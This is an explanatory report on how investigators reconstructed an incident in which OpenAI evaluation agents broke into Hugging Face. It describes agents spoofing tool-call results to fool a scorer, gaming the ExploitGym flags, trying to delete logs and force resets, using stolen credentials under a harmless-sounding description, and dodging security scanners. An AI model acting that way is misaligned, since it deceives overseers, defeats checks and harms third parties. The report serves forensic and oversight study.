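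Much of this went into systematic searches. For each of 12 behaviours, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to delete messages, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in sections. It listed the most relevant entries in each section, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and wrote a report. The researchers read the reports and checked extracts from the transcripts.

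False alarms are fairly easy to catch in a system like this, because a person can read what the model has flagged. The search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten hits, and the team judged three to six of them to be genuine. Cases the model fails to flag are much harder to find, and an early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls altogether.

Investigators can measure such misses by having people read a random selection of the sections in which the model found nothing. If the behaviour is rare, this takes a lot of reading, since thousands of sections may contain no example. Investigators could also insert a known number of invented examples into copies of the transcripts and count how many the model finds, though real examples may be subtler.

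Wijk and colleagues describe errors they found in their AI agents' analysis. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. The researchers did not have time to read much of the output of some searches, so using AI had partly replaced the problem of reading transcripts with the problem of reading reports about them.

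More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

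This kind of error is worse than occasional random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many transcripts. A reader that is consistently too charitable distorts them all in the same way, and a second reader based on the same model is likely to do the same. Wijk and colleagues warn that their examples may make the agents look better intentioned, or more capable and better coordinated, than they were.

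The researchers also could not rule out that the analysing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deliberately deceived them. It had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack and had cooperated in activity it recognised as forbidden. Reading about agents that worked together against their instructions might have made it more inclined to protect them. The researchers noticed no specific lie, but they are not confident they would have detected one.

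Using a model from another developer would help check for both problems. Hugging Face happened to provide a similar check by reading its logs with GLM-5.2. Any sympathy or loyalty in GPT-5.6 Sol cannot explain where the two reconstructions agree, but it could still have affected the account of the agents' reasoning, for which Hugging Face had no comparable evidence.

Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They add that without AI, they could not have done an investigation like this in the time they had.

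### How well models find the faulty step

Researchers have also measured a narrower skill, finding the point where a failed run went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

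TRAIL, introduced by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues in 2025, contains 148 records of agent runs in which people marked every error they found. A model has to give both the location and the type of each error. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) reports better results from instructing the model to infer a hidden cause for the failure, propose a correction, and predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded. On Who&When, this method found the right step in 47% of the automatically generated logs and 29% of the hand-built ones, compared with 17% and 12% for the baseline. All these scores date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model can do.

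The tests also differ from a real investigation in ways that a stronger model would not change. Their records are far shorter than the transcripts from OpenAI, and each is already known to contain an error. Who&When also assumes that one step decided the outcome. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent posted the exposed credentials, others found ways into the servers, and hundreds more reused what they had learned. Several of those steps may have been necessary, and if one agent had not taken a particular step, another might have taken it an hour later.

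## When the system may have altered its own records

The METR team reconstructed the July 2026 intrusion largely from transcripts that some of the agents had tried to falsify. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain spoofed tool calls, in which the recorded command or result differs from what happened. The spoofs the team found were small and easy to spot, but that doesn't establish how far investigators can trust the remaining records.

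### Anti-forensics before AI agents

Human intruders have long interfered with the evidence of what they did, which forensic researchers call anti-forensics. In *Arriving at an Anti-forensics Consensus* (2006), Ryan Harris divides it into four kinds: destroying evidence, hiding it, preventing its creation and counterfeiting it. An intruder on the shop's server could delete the log, move it where nobody would look, turn off logging beforehand or write false entries. Counterfeiting is probably the worst for an investigator, because a plausible false log may not arouse suspicion the way a missing one does.

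Simson Garfinkel's *Anti-Forensics* (2007) also describes attacks on the software that investigators use to read evidence. Data built to trigger a bug in a forensic program can make it crash or report the wrong thing. Similarly, OpenAI found that its models sometimes produced output meant to mislead the automated grader that would read it. Investigators now use AI models to read transcripts, and such output could mislead those models too.

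Concealment often leaves traces of its own. In *Evaluating Commercial Counter-Forensic Tools* (2005), Matthew Geiger tested six commercial programs designed to erase records of a computer's use. All six left data that an analyst could recover, and each left a recognisable fingerprint. This is encouraging, but Geiger could only test tools he could obtain, so his study would miss an intruder's private tool that left no trace.

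### The spoofed tool calls

The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer. They had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer without solving the task. But the paper that introduced ExploitGym led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not set up this check. The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks.

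At least 20% of the agents in the team's set expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. An earlier estimate of around 50% used looser criteria, which included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. At least a dozen agents helped develop the spoofing, and nearly a hundred reproduced it. On 9 July the agents could only add false text to a genuine result, but by the morning of 11 July they could make the transcript show one command while a different one ran.

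In one test, the transcript shows a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST", with no pause. All the successful spoofs the team found were experiments like this. The team also looked for subtler spoofs, and for agents that had spoofed many calls in pursuit of a larger goal, and found neither.

An agent had to set up the spoofing through actions that appear in its own transcript, and it could not see any result that the transcript did not also show. An investigator reading the transcript can therefore look for the preparations even where the false result is plausible.

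The count of 96 is a minimum, because Wijk and colleagues know that their search missed some cases, including spoofing by the agent that had started the message board. They attribute the misses to gaps in the transcripts and to the AI model that read them, which had trouble following programs running in the background.

The team nearly missed the spoofing. Its first sweep for deception covered only 10 to 30 transcripts and did not find it. If 7% of transcripts contain a spoof, a random sample of ten will include none 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰), and a sample of thirty 11% of the time. The first sweep may have included no spoofs by chance, or the model may have failed to detect those it was given. The team found the spoofing only on its third visit to OpenAI, and then added a dedicated search for it.

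### Attempts to change earlier entries

A spoofed call can falsify only the records that come after it. Agents that had already seen their flag wanted to remove the entry showing that they had, because they expected the scorer to look for the flag's first appearance.

Many of the agents edited or deleted logs of their actions that they could reach from inside their containers. This did not affect the transcripts, which came from a different source, according to Wijk and colleagues. The agents usually suspected this but tried anyway. Others hoped to trigger a container reset, which would have erased the recent part of the transcript.

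The team saw no agent succeed in changing or deleting a past entry by 13 July. A reset would have erased some of the evidence that an agent had caused it, so the team might have missed a success. Wijk and colleagues still think a missed success is unlikely, because the agents put great effort into causing resets and kept failing. They did find weak circumstantial evidence that the spoofing experiments accidentally caused some resets, which would have destroyed records.

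The agents very often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, such as scanners for leaked passwords. They rarely reasoned about how to evade people, and that reasoning was weak. In one of the clearer examples, an agent choosing among stolen Hugging Face credentials picked the account that looked most established, so that the owner of a dataset would be more likely to approve its request for access.

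OpenAI likewise found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims but less reassuring about the records, because a human investigator may read the same transcript as an automated scorer. A result faked for the scorer will then mislead the investigator too.

### Whether OpenAI's account conflicts with METR's

One statement in OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict the METR team's findings. OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues report that agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts, which OpenAI had supplied.

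The two accounts are compatible if "affected" means that somebody changed a stored log. In spoofing, the agent's machine sends back a false result and the harness accurately records that result, so no stored log is changed. On this reading, OpenAI's statement matches the team's finding that no agent edited a past entry.

They could also be compatible if the graders and monitors read some other record, captured at a point the agents could not influence, but it is unclear which record that would be. No scorer read the ExploitGym transcripts in July, and OpenAI was not monitoring the chain of thought in those evaluations. It is also unclear whether the sentence covers training or evaluation, since the passage discusses both.

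If OpenAI instead meant that the contents of those logs remained accurate, and the logs are the transcripts it gave the METR team, the statement is wrong for at least 96 runs.

The first reading seems the most likely. OpenAI had commented on a draft that included the spoofing, so it would be odd to deny the finding outright a few days later. Wijk and colleagues also guess that a scoring model, had there been one, would have read transcripts like theirs, which counts against a separate record. OpenAI's wording is still unhelpful, because a reader could easily conclude that its monitors would have seen what the agents really did.

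OpenAI could settle the question by saying which logs it means and at what point its software captures them. Someone could then check those logs for the spoofed calls from the 96 transcripts. If "SPOOFTEST" appears there too, OpenAI's statement can be correct only in the narrow sense. If the logs contain the command that really ran, the statement is correct in the broader sense, and OpenAI should have given the METR team those logs.

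### How often developers report concealment

Other evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes earlier versions of the model that took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then concealed them. This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case where the model gave itself permission to edit something off limits, removed the traces, and described the removal as innocent tidying.

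Anthropic's figures for later models cover rule-breaking in general, not only concealment. While monitoring Claude Opus 5 inside the company, it caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to use a service illegitimately. Anthropic puts these at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model), similar to the rate for Mythos 5. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reports a rate below 0.01% for the behaviour it flagged, and it found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight. Because the later figures include other kinds of rule-breaking, they are not evidence that concealment became ten times as common after Mythos Preview.

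The METR team's much higher figure of 7% measures something different. It is a share of whole transcripts, each of which may contain thousands of actions, and the team studied only agents that had come across the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if none of those outside the studied group spoofed anything, the share among all of them would be below 0.5%. Many of the agents on the board also had an impossible task and ready-made spoofing tools from other agents, conditions that few users of a commercial model would reproduce.

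A very low rate can still produce many cases. If a model hid evidence of its actions in just under one in 100,000 interactions, it would do so almost 100 times in ten million. All these figures count only detected concealment, so if monitoring catches one case in five, the true rate is five times the published one.

### What it means to find no tampering

Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent seriously falsified its records, and that a search would detect 90% of such cases. In 1,000 such investigations, the agent would have seriously falsified its records in 100. The search would detect 90 of those and miss 10. Assuming no false alarms, it would also find nothing in the other 900. Serious falsification would therefore be present in 10 of the 910 cases where the search found nothing, so finding nothing lowers its probability from 10% to about 1%.

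If the search detects only 20% of tampering cases, it misses 80 of the 100. It then finds nothing in 980 investigations, 80 of which involve tampering. Finding nothing therefore lowers the chance of tampering only from 10% to about 8%.

In general, if p is the probability of tampering before the search and d is the probability that the search would detect it, the probability that remains after finding nothing is:

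p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Probability before the search | Search detects 90% | Search detects 50% | Search detects 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 33% | 44% |

Nobody knows d for skilled concealment. Investigators can estimate it for crude tampering by planting fakes in copies of the transcripts, but this only tests for methods they can think of. Past incidents don't help much, because the known cases are the ones that somebody detected. If an agent left no sign of falsification in a transcript, d would be zero for any search of that transcript, and searching it would leave the probability unchanged.

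OpenAI's remark that its models are highly explicit about deception in their chain of thought has the same weakness. It describes the attempts OpenAI noticed, and an attempt the model never wrote about would have been harder to notice.

Concluding from monitoring that nothing serious has happened requires some confidence in the detection rate, d. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it believes the model is not capable enough of deception to invalidate the company's evidence. This may well be right, but the judgement has to be made again for each new model. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is better at avoiding monitoring. A detection rate measured on an older model might therefore be too high for Astra.

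Wijk and colleagues accept that sufficiently ambitious tampering might not be detectable from a transcript. But they argue that there is a large gap between the crude tests they saw and tampering that erases all evidence of itself. If agents had progressed that far, the transcripts should also contain attempts of intermediate severity, such as a longer deception that half succeeded. They found none. They also saw no messages in which agents announced such a success, though they did not search the board thoroughly for these.

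The argument can be strong even if each intermediate attempt is hard to spot. If agents would have needed ten such attempts before they succeeded, and the search had a 30% chance of noticing each one, the chance of missing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. In effect, d, the chance of detecting tampering, rises from near zero to 97%. If the search finds no attempts, a 10% prior probability of tampering falls to about 0.3%.

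Those numbers are invented, and they assume that each attempt has an independent chance of being discovered. If one model reads all the transcripts and tends to miss this kind of tampering, it may miss all ten attempts for the same reason. The argument also assumes that agents learn in many small steps and that those steps fall within the records the team had.

That is a fair description of 7 to 13 July. The agents developed their methods in the open, shared them on the board and suffered the consequences of their mistakes. In one five-minute period, seven agents stopped running, apparently because a spoofing experiment had disabled them. No more than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. The same group is unlikely to have perfected a much harder technique without leaving any sign of it.

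The argument is weaker for the following week, when agents gained far more control over OpenAI's systems. Wijk and colleagues had no transcripts from that period and cannot rule out that agents succeeded then. The argument would also be weaker for a single capable agent that had learned concealment in training, because its failed attempts would be in the training records.

### Records that the agent cannot reach

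Investigators have dealt with untrustworthy machines before by recording their activity from outside. Clifford Stoll's *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988) describes an intruder who gained full privileges on the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory's computers and could have found or altered any monitoring program there. Stoll therefore attached printers and recorders to the incoming lines to capture every keystroke. Nobody could see or change this equipment from inside the computers.

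Records held by other organisations serve the same purpose. A false account of the July attack would have had to match Hugging Face's logs, the logs of the outside code sandbox and the files at the storage service. The agents had high-level access to some of these systems, so they might have been able to alter some of the records. But changing all of them consistently would have been much harder than changing one transcript.

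Comparing two records can also reveal individual spoofs. If an agent disguised the command that posted a message, the message would be on the board but no matching action would be in the transcript. The METR team found the exact action for 93 out of 100 messages, which is modest evidence against widespread spoofing. This check covers only actions that left a message on the board, and a command that ran and finished inside the agent's own sandbox may have left no second record.

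The second source's failures have to be independent of the first's. Suppose that two searches each detect half of all tampering. If their misses are independent, together they detect 75%, and a 10% prior probability of tampering falls to 2.7% when neither finds any. If both rely on the same model and miss the same cases, the second search may add nothing, and the probability stays at the 5.3% reached after the first. Similarly, two logs that both copy the result reported by the agent's machine will match even if the call was spoofed.

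Keeping the log outside the agent's reach is therefore necessary but not enough. It protected the July transcripts from editing, but false results still entered them from machines that the agents controlled. Detecting false results requires a record of what ran, made by something the agent does not control. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents gained full control of the virtual machine layer around their containers, so the recorder would have had to sit further out, for example on the underlying host or at the network's edge.

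## Identifying which model and which operator acted

Even an accurate record of the commands that reached a server may not show who was behind them. Attribution can involve up to four separate claims:

1. An AI agent acted, and not a person or an ordinary program.
2. A particular model produced the agent's decisions.
3. A particular person or organisation ran the agent.
4. Someone intended the result.

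Investigators may need separate evidence to establish that an agent acted, which model it used, who ran it, and what that person intended. Suppose a stranger's agent breaks into the shop's database and deletes a table. The log might show that an agent did it, and even that the agent ran on an open-weight model from China. But anyone in the world can download that model, so identifying it reveals little about who ran the agent. If investigators then trace the agent to a student in Leeds, they still have to establish intent, because the student may have meant to test their own website and mistyped the address.

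Scholars of cyberattacks drew similar distinctions before AI agents existed. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe three levels of attribution: tactical (how an attack worked), operational (what kind of operation it was), and strategic (who was responsible and why). They treat attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty at each level rather than a puzzle with a single solution.

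*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) does something similar for cyber operations that a state's AI system starts. It treats which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as independent findings. It also cites the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of international law and cyber operations, in which an attack's origin in government infrastructure is "usually insufficient evidence" against that government, because an intruder may have taken over the machines.

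### Signs of machine action

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists several signs of an AI attacker: parallel execution, repeated actions, invented details in the logs, and attack paths that a human would not take. Rob T. Lee, one of its authors, adds in a post for the training company SANS that such an attacker doesn't pause between phases or tire of failure. Most of these signs have other possible explanations.

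| Sign | What else could explain it | Strength on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, without pauses | Any automated attack tool | Weak |
| Many actions in parallel | A team, or one person running many scripts | Weak |
| Repeated actions | A badly written script | Weak |
| Paths a human would not take | An unusual human, or an analyst's narrow idea of what is usual | Uncertain |
| Invented details | A person who used a model to write code, or who planted them | Fairly strong evidence that a model wrote the text |

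Speed is more informative when the attacker also adapts. A script is fast but follows a fixed plan, and a person can adapt but needs time to think. An attacker that responds sensibly to unfamiliar error messages within seconds, thousands of times over a weekend, is probably using a language model.

Investigators may dismiss unfamiliar details as invented when they are genuine. Lee describes logs full of agents' monologues and test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell the test code from real rootkits. The test code may have been left over from the agents' assignment. If so, it was a real clue to where they came from.

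On websites, investigators can also study how a visitor types and moves the mouse. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post on a forum. Some agents pasted in whole passages or jumped to a button without moving the pointer across the page. A classifier trained on such differences detected all seven agents, while the commercial service Cloudflare detected one. Wang and colleagues caution that future agents may behave more like people. The method also can't use mouse movements to identify an intruder who works through a command line, because there are none.

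None of these signs can rule out human direction. An operator who gives an agent one instruction an hour may leave no trace on the victim's server. Hugging Face was right to call its attacker autonomous, but confirming this required records from the company that had run the agents.

### How Hugging Face's attacker was identified

By 16 July Hugging Face had correctly recognised that an autonomous agent system was involved, but it had not identified the model. It suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, both consistent with an operator who wanted to attack. It did not suggest a laboratory's own test, although the security-research harness was a hint of one.

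The operator was harder to identify because the agents attacked from a sandbox they had taken over at another company, so their traffic did not come directly from OpenAI. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), investigators can at first trace an agent's lineage (the laboratory that built it, the training that shaped it and the deployment that gave it autonomy), but this lineage becomes harder to trace as the agent acquires its own infrastructure.

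On 20 July, the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' stored files linked those agents to the attack on Hugging Face. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, OpenAI asked for help revoking the credentials and learned that they no longer worked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own inquiry had found the storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

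These three traces differ in strength:

- **The credentials** would be strong evidence if they were secret. But the agents used some that Hugging Face users had accidentally published, which an unrelated intruder could also have found. OpenAI's report doesn't specify which kind the two matching credentials were, and says that the match made it possible that both companies were investigating the same incident.
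- **The storage account** linked both inquiries to one staging area. However, the agents had got in with a credential that was already public, so someone else could have used the account too.
- **The server name** pointed most directly to OpenAI, because the server was inside its research network. It could not show who had acted from that network, and an outsider who had broken into OpenAI might have left the same trace.

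All three are very unlikely to have matched by coincidence. The agents' transcripts, which only OpenAI had, could then show that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

Identifying the model and operator therefore depended heavily on OpenAI. It began looking because of an alert on 19 July about activity that, by its account, had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. It preserved the stored files, contacted Hugging Face and then publicly acknowledged its role, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Had OpenAI stayed silent, Hugging Face would still have had the server name, and it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. That might eventually have led to OpenAI, but it would have taken much longer, and OpenAI could more easily have denied involvement.

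Without OpenAI's help, identifying the model would have been even harder, because outsiders had no samples of the unreleased research model's behaviour to compare against. The model responsible can also differ between actions. OpenAI attributes the main chain of intrusion to the research model, but a GPT-5.6 agent separately ran code on another Hugging Face worker, and a different one read ten protected rows from a dataset.

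*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to illustrate why it is generally hard to trace an agent to the account behind it. The victim sees the agent's actions but not the account. The company that hosts the model has logs linked to accounts, but it doesn't see what the agent did elsewhere or know which of the many sessions it hosts caused the harm.

### Recognising a model by its behaviour

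Victims could narrow this gap on their own if each model left a recognisable fingerprint. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy systems, known as honeypots, to attract intruders and collect such evidence. A decoy might offer passwords but first ask the visitor to name its model and justify the request in writing.

One method accepts the model name an agent declares if the name looks valid. Otherwise, it compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. It counts the runs of two to five characters in the text, gives rare runs more weight, and picks the model whose samples have the most similar weighted counts.

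The combined method identified the right model from 15 candidates in 90–92% of runs. Most of that success came from agents correctly declaring which model they were. Declared names alone identified the right model in 84–90% of runs, and the agents' writing alone did so in 36–54%. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time.

Pasquini and colleagues then told six models to give a false name, and the models did so in 92% of runs. The combined method's accuracy fell to 8% because it relied on the declared names. The writing alone was still enough to identify the right model in 77% of runs, although this was an easier test with fewer models and a single, familiar task. The combined method's accuracy rose to 79% when it used a declared name only if samples of that model were on file. But none of the three false names belonged to a model on file, so the test doesn't show how well this fix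 would work if an agent gave the name of a model that was.

The harness leaves different traces. Some harnesses mask part of any password in a tool's output before the model reads it. If an agent then tries to log in with the masked password, the defender learns that the agent's harness masks passwords this way. Pasquini and colleagues used this and two other kinds of test to identify the right harness, out of four, in 92% of runs.

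These methods need decoys in place before the attack, but other researchers work from traces that an agent leaves anyway. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier system, Trace, that identified the model family from shell commands in 98% of sessions. It only had to choose among seven models, each from a different family, in a single scenario, so its accuracy in a real intrusion could be much lower.

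*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) shows how much identifying a model from its behaviour depends on the test conditions. The researchers trained a classifier to identify 14 models from their clicks, scrolling and timing on websites. Its F1 scores, which combine how many of a model's sessions it finds with how often it is right when it names that model, ranged from 45% to 96% across models and sets of tasks. When the classifier was trained on one harness and tested on another, accuracy fell almost to chance. Training on both restored the average to 74–81%, but investigators of a real attack may not know which harness was used or have samples from it.

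A classifier that must choose from a list will name a listed model even when the true model isn't on it. If it is right 90% of the time for listed models, but 30% of intruders use unlisted ones, only 63% of its answers will be right (0.7 × 0.9). Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could recognise an unlisted model. It scored above 0.6 for most models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but below 0.5 for one model on three of the four sets of tasks. The model used in the attack on Hugging Face would have been unlisted because it was unreleased.

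Investigators can do better if they can question the agent. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) ask it to copy awkward strings exactly into a tool call. Models divide text into tokens differently, so they make different mistakes, and they also correct them differently. In a test of six models, five of which were told to pose as GPT-4o, this method identified the model with 96% accuracy using 50 strings and 65% using one. The first mistake alone could not distinguish two models with the same tokens, but the sequence of corrections usually could.

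This would suit the shop if it suspected its supplier of secretly substituting a cheaper model. But the shop cannot question an intruder who has already left. The 96% also applies only when the harness is known and unchanged.

### Planted clues and imitation

Fingerprints can also be forged. In February 2018 a destructive program called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky found that a hidden part of the file, which records the tools used to build it, exactly matched earlier malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. They then noticed that this record didn't fit the rest of the program and concluded that someone had copied it there to mislead investigators. In 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

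The false clue was an exact match, and an investigator who checked nothing else would have blamed the wrong country. Kaspersky discovered the deception by checking whether the clue was consistent with the rest of the file. Investigators can check an agent's declared name in the same way, by comparing it with the agent's writing and the behaviour of its harness.

AI may make it easier for attackers to imitate other hacking groups. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 public descriptions of five state-linked hacking groups and had it imitate each one in attacks on test networks. In the ten experiments where the attackers succeeded, 55–80% of their techniques appeared in the imitated group's public profile. Balassone and colleagues conclude that this fundamentally undermines identifying attackers by their techniques.

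That conclusion goes further than the figure supports. Many groups share common techniques, so an overlap of this size would not necessarily fool an analyst, who would also look at infrastructure, timing and choice of victims. In eight of the ten experiments, the agents also used the defenders' own management software against them, which no profile had told them to do, so the model left a common trace even while imitating different groups.

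The scale of an attack is also becoming a weaker clue to who the operator is. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. An investigator who inferred from the scale of that campaign that a state or a large team was behind it would have been wrong.

### Attribution by the model's provider

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had found through its own customer accounts. Unlike Hugging Face, it therefore knew which model was involved and could read the operator's instructions. Anthropic said that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code against about thirty targets, with Claude doing 80–90% of the work and people making a few key decisions. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

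Critics objected that Anthropic had published little evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file hashes, which other defenders use to look for the same attacker.

This criticism applies more strongly to some claims than to others. A provider can usually tell that its own model acted, and there is little reason to doubt Anthropic on that. The share of work done by Claude is harder to accept without the logs, because it depends on how Anthropic counted. The link to the Chinese state is the hardest to check, since account records can show payments, addresses and working hours but seldom who gave the orders. Anthropic may have had good reasons to protect its sources and the victims, but outsiders still have to rely on its account. Later summaries add no confirmation. Bricklayer, for example,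 describes GTG-1002 as a nation-state actor, but its article is based on Anthropic's findings.

Investigators can sometimes obtain evidence from the operator's side without the provider's help. Pasquini and colleagues cite a campaign in which the attacker accidentally left session logs and configuration files exposed. The security firm Palo Alto Networks used these to identify the model as DeepSeek and the harness as Hermes Agent.

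### Identifiers for agents

Agents can also identify themselves routinely. Wang and colleagues describe Web Bot Auth, an emerging system in which an automated visitor signs part of each web request with a secret key. A website can check the signature, which is much harder to fake than a written name. But the scheme is voluntary, so malicious operators can leave the signature out.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent sign every tool call with a key tied to its own identifier, and that the signed records be stored in a tamper-evident hash tree. It claims that nobody could then deny a past action or alter its record. This is too strong, because a signature proves only that someone used the key, and OpenAI's agents used a stolen key to create valid administrator credentials. Signatures would still help investigate ordinary accidents, for example by showing which of the shop's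 two agents deleted a table.

Chocron and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require agents to carry an identifier:

1. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it.
2. The agent passes the text to its model, so the text enters the provider's logs.
3. The authorised body sends the provider the canary and a narrow time window.
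4. The provider searches its logs for the canary and finds the account.

In their tests, this worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to evade it. Against operators who rewrite incoming text, the method uses a distinctive combination of subject, tone or layout that the agent needs for its task, so removing it makes the agent less effective. The credentials that connected the two inquiries in July worked rather like accidental canaries, because Hugging Face recognised them in files from OpenAI's side.

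The method works only while the agent is still reading new material, and only if the provider keeps logs. It doesn't cover models that operators run on their own machines. It also depends on the provider being honest, and in the Hugging Face case the provider was the operator under investigation. Even a successful search identifies only an account, which may be stolen.

### Whether anyone intended the result

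OpenAI says its agents' actions were unintended and a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. This is a claim about the company's intent, and the agents' conduct is only indirect evidence for it. For example, their habit of only simulating destructive cloud requests suggests some caution but doesn't show what OpenAI's staff wanted.

There is better evidence that OpenAI did not plan the intrusion. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and on 17 July the company wrote to Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data. Both would be odd if OpenAI had planned the intrusion, and no published evidence suggests that it did.

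OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards and had restarted the tests after a serious compromise, so the event was not a pure accident, despite the lack of intent. On his blog, Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier asks why the United States isn't charging OpenAI under its main computer crime law. He compares the case with the Morris worm, an experiment by the student Robert Morris that spread across the early internet in 1988. A reader replied that OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness, and that intent would be harder to prove than it was against Morris.

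In 1991 an appeals court upheld Morris's conviction because he had intended to enter computers without permission, even if he hadn't intended the damage. OpenAI intended its agents to attack test software in a sandbox, but there is no sign that anyone there intended them to enter Hugging Face's servers.

*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system's autonomy can shield the people behind it by obscuring what they intended and could have foreseen. It proposes tracing the system's conduct back to the human choices that shaped it. In OpenAI's case, those choices include the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue and the decision to resume testing on 7 July. Hugging Face's logs cannot show what the decision-makers knew at the time.

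## Replaying the run and testing possible causes

Once investigators know which model acted, they still need to find out why. A transcript usually suggests several possible causes, which investigators can test in three ways. They can look for what changed before the behaviour appeared, run the model again on the recorded inputs (a replay), or replay the run with one element altered to see whether the behaviour changes.

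### What each test can show

Suppose the shop's agent had tidied the database every week for three months without trouble before the deletion. The owner would ask what was different this time, and might find that the supplier had installed a new checkpoint on Monday and an employee had reworded the instructions on Tuesday. This comparison takes little effort and needs no access to the model. But both changes came before the deletion, so the owner can't tell from the dates alone which of them mattered, if either did. The comparison also misses causes that were there all along, such as the table's misleading name.

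Replaying the run unchanged tests whether the recorded conditions are enough to produce the behaviour. If the agent deletes the table again, the log probably contains whatever caused the deletion, and the owner no longer needs an explanation from outside the log, such as an intruder using the agent's password. The replay can't show which of the recorded conditions were responsible.

An altered replay can test whether new wording in the agent's instructions led it to delete the table. The owner could restore the old instructions, leave everything else unchanged and run the agent many times. If the agent deletes the table in 20 of 100 runs with the new wording and in none of 100 with the old, the wording affects how often the deletion happens. Researchers call an alteration an ablation when it removes something. Altered replays are the closest AI investigators come to the bench tests that aviation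 investigators run on recovered parts.

If the deletion required both the vague instruction and the misleading name, fixing either one would prevent it. An investigator who fixed the instruction first and saw the deletions stop might stop testing there and report only one of the two causes.

Investigators can replay only the step before the deletion by giving the model the transcript up to that point. Anthropic did something similar when it re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the target was real. This saves money and holds the earlier steps constant, but it can't test causes that affected those steps.

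### Why a replay rarely repeats exactly

The most obvious obstacle is sampling, the random choice among likely next tokens. An investigator can remove it by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, the outputs can differ. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI lab Thinking Machines gave an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

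All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The answers split further at later tokens.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, one 4 at a time, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

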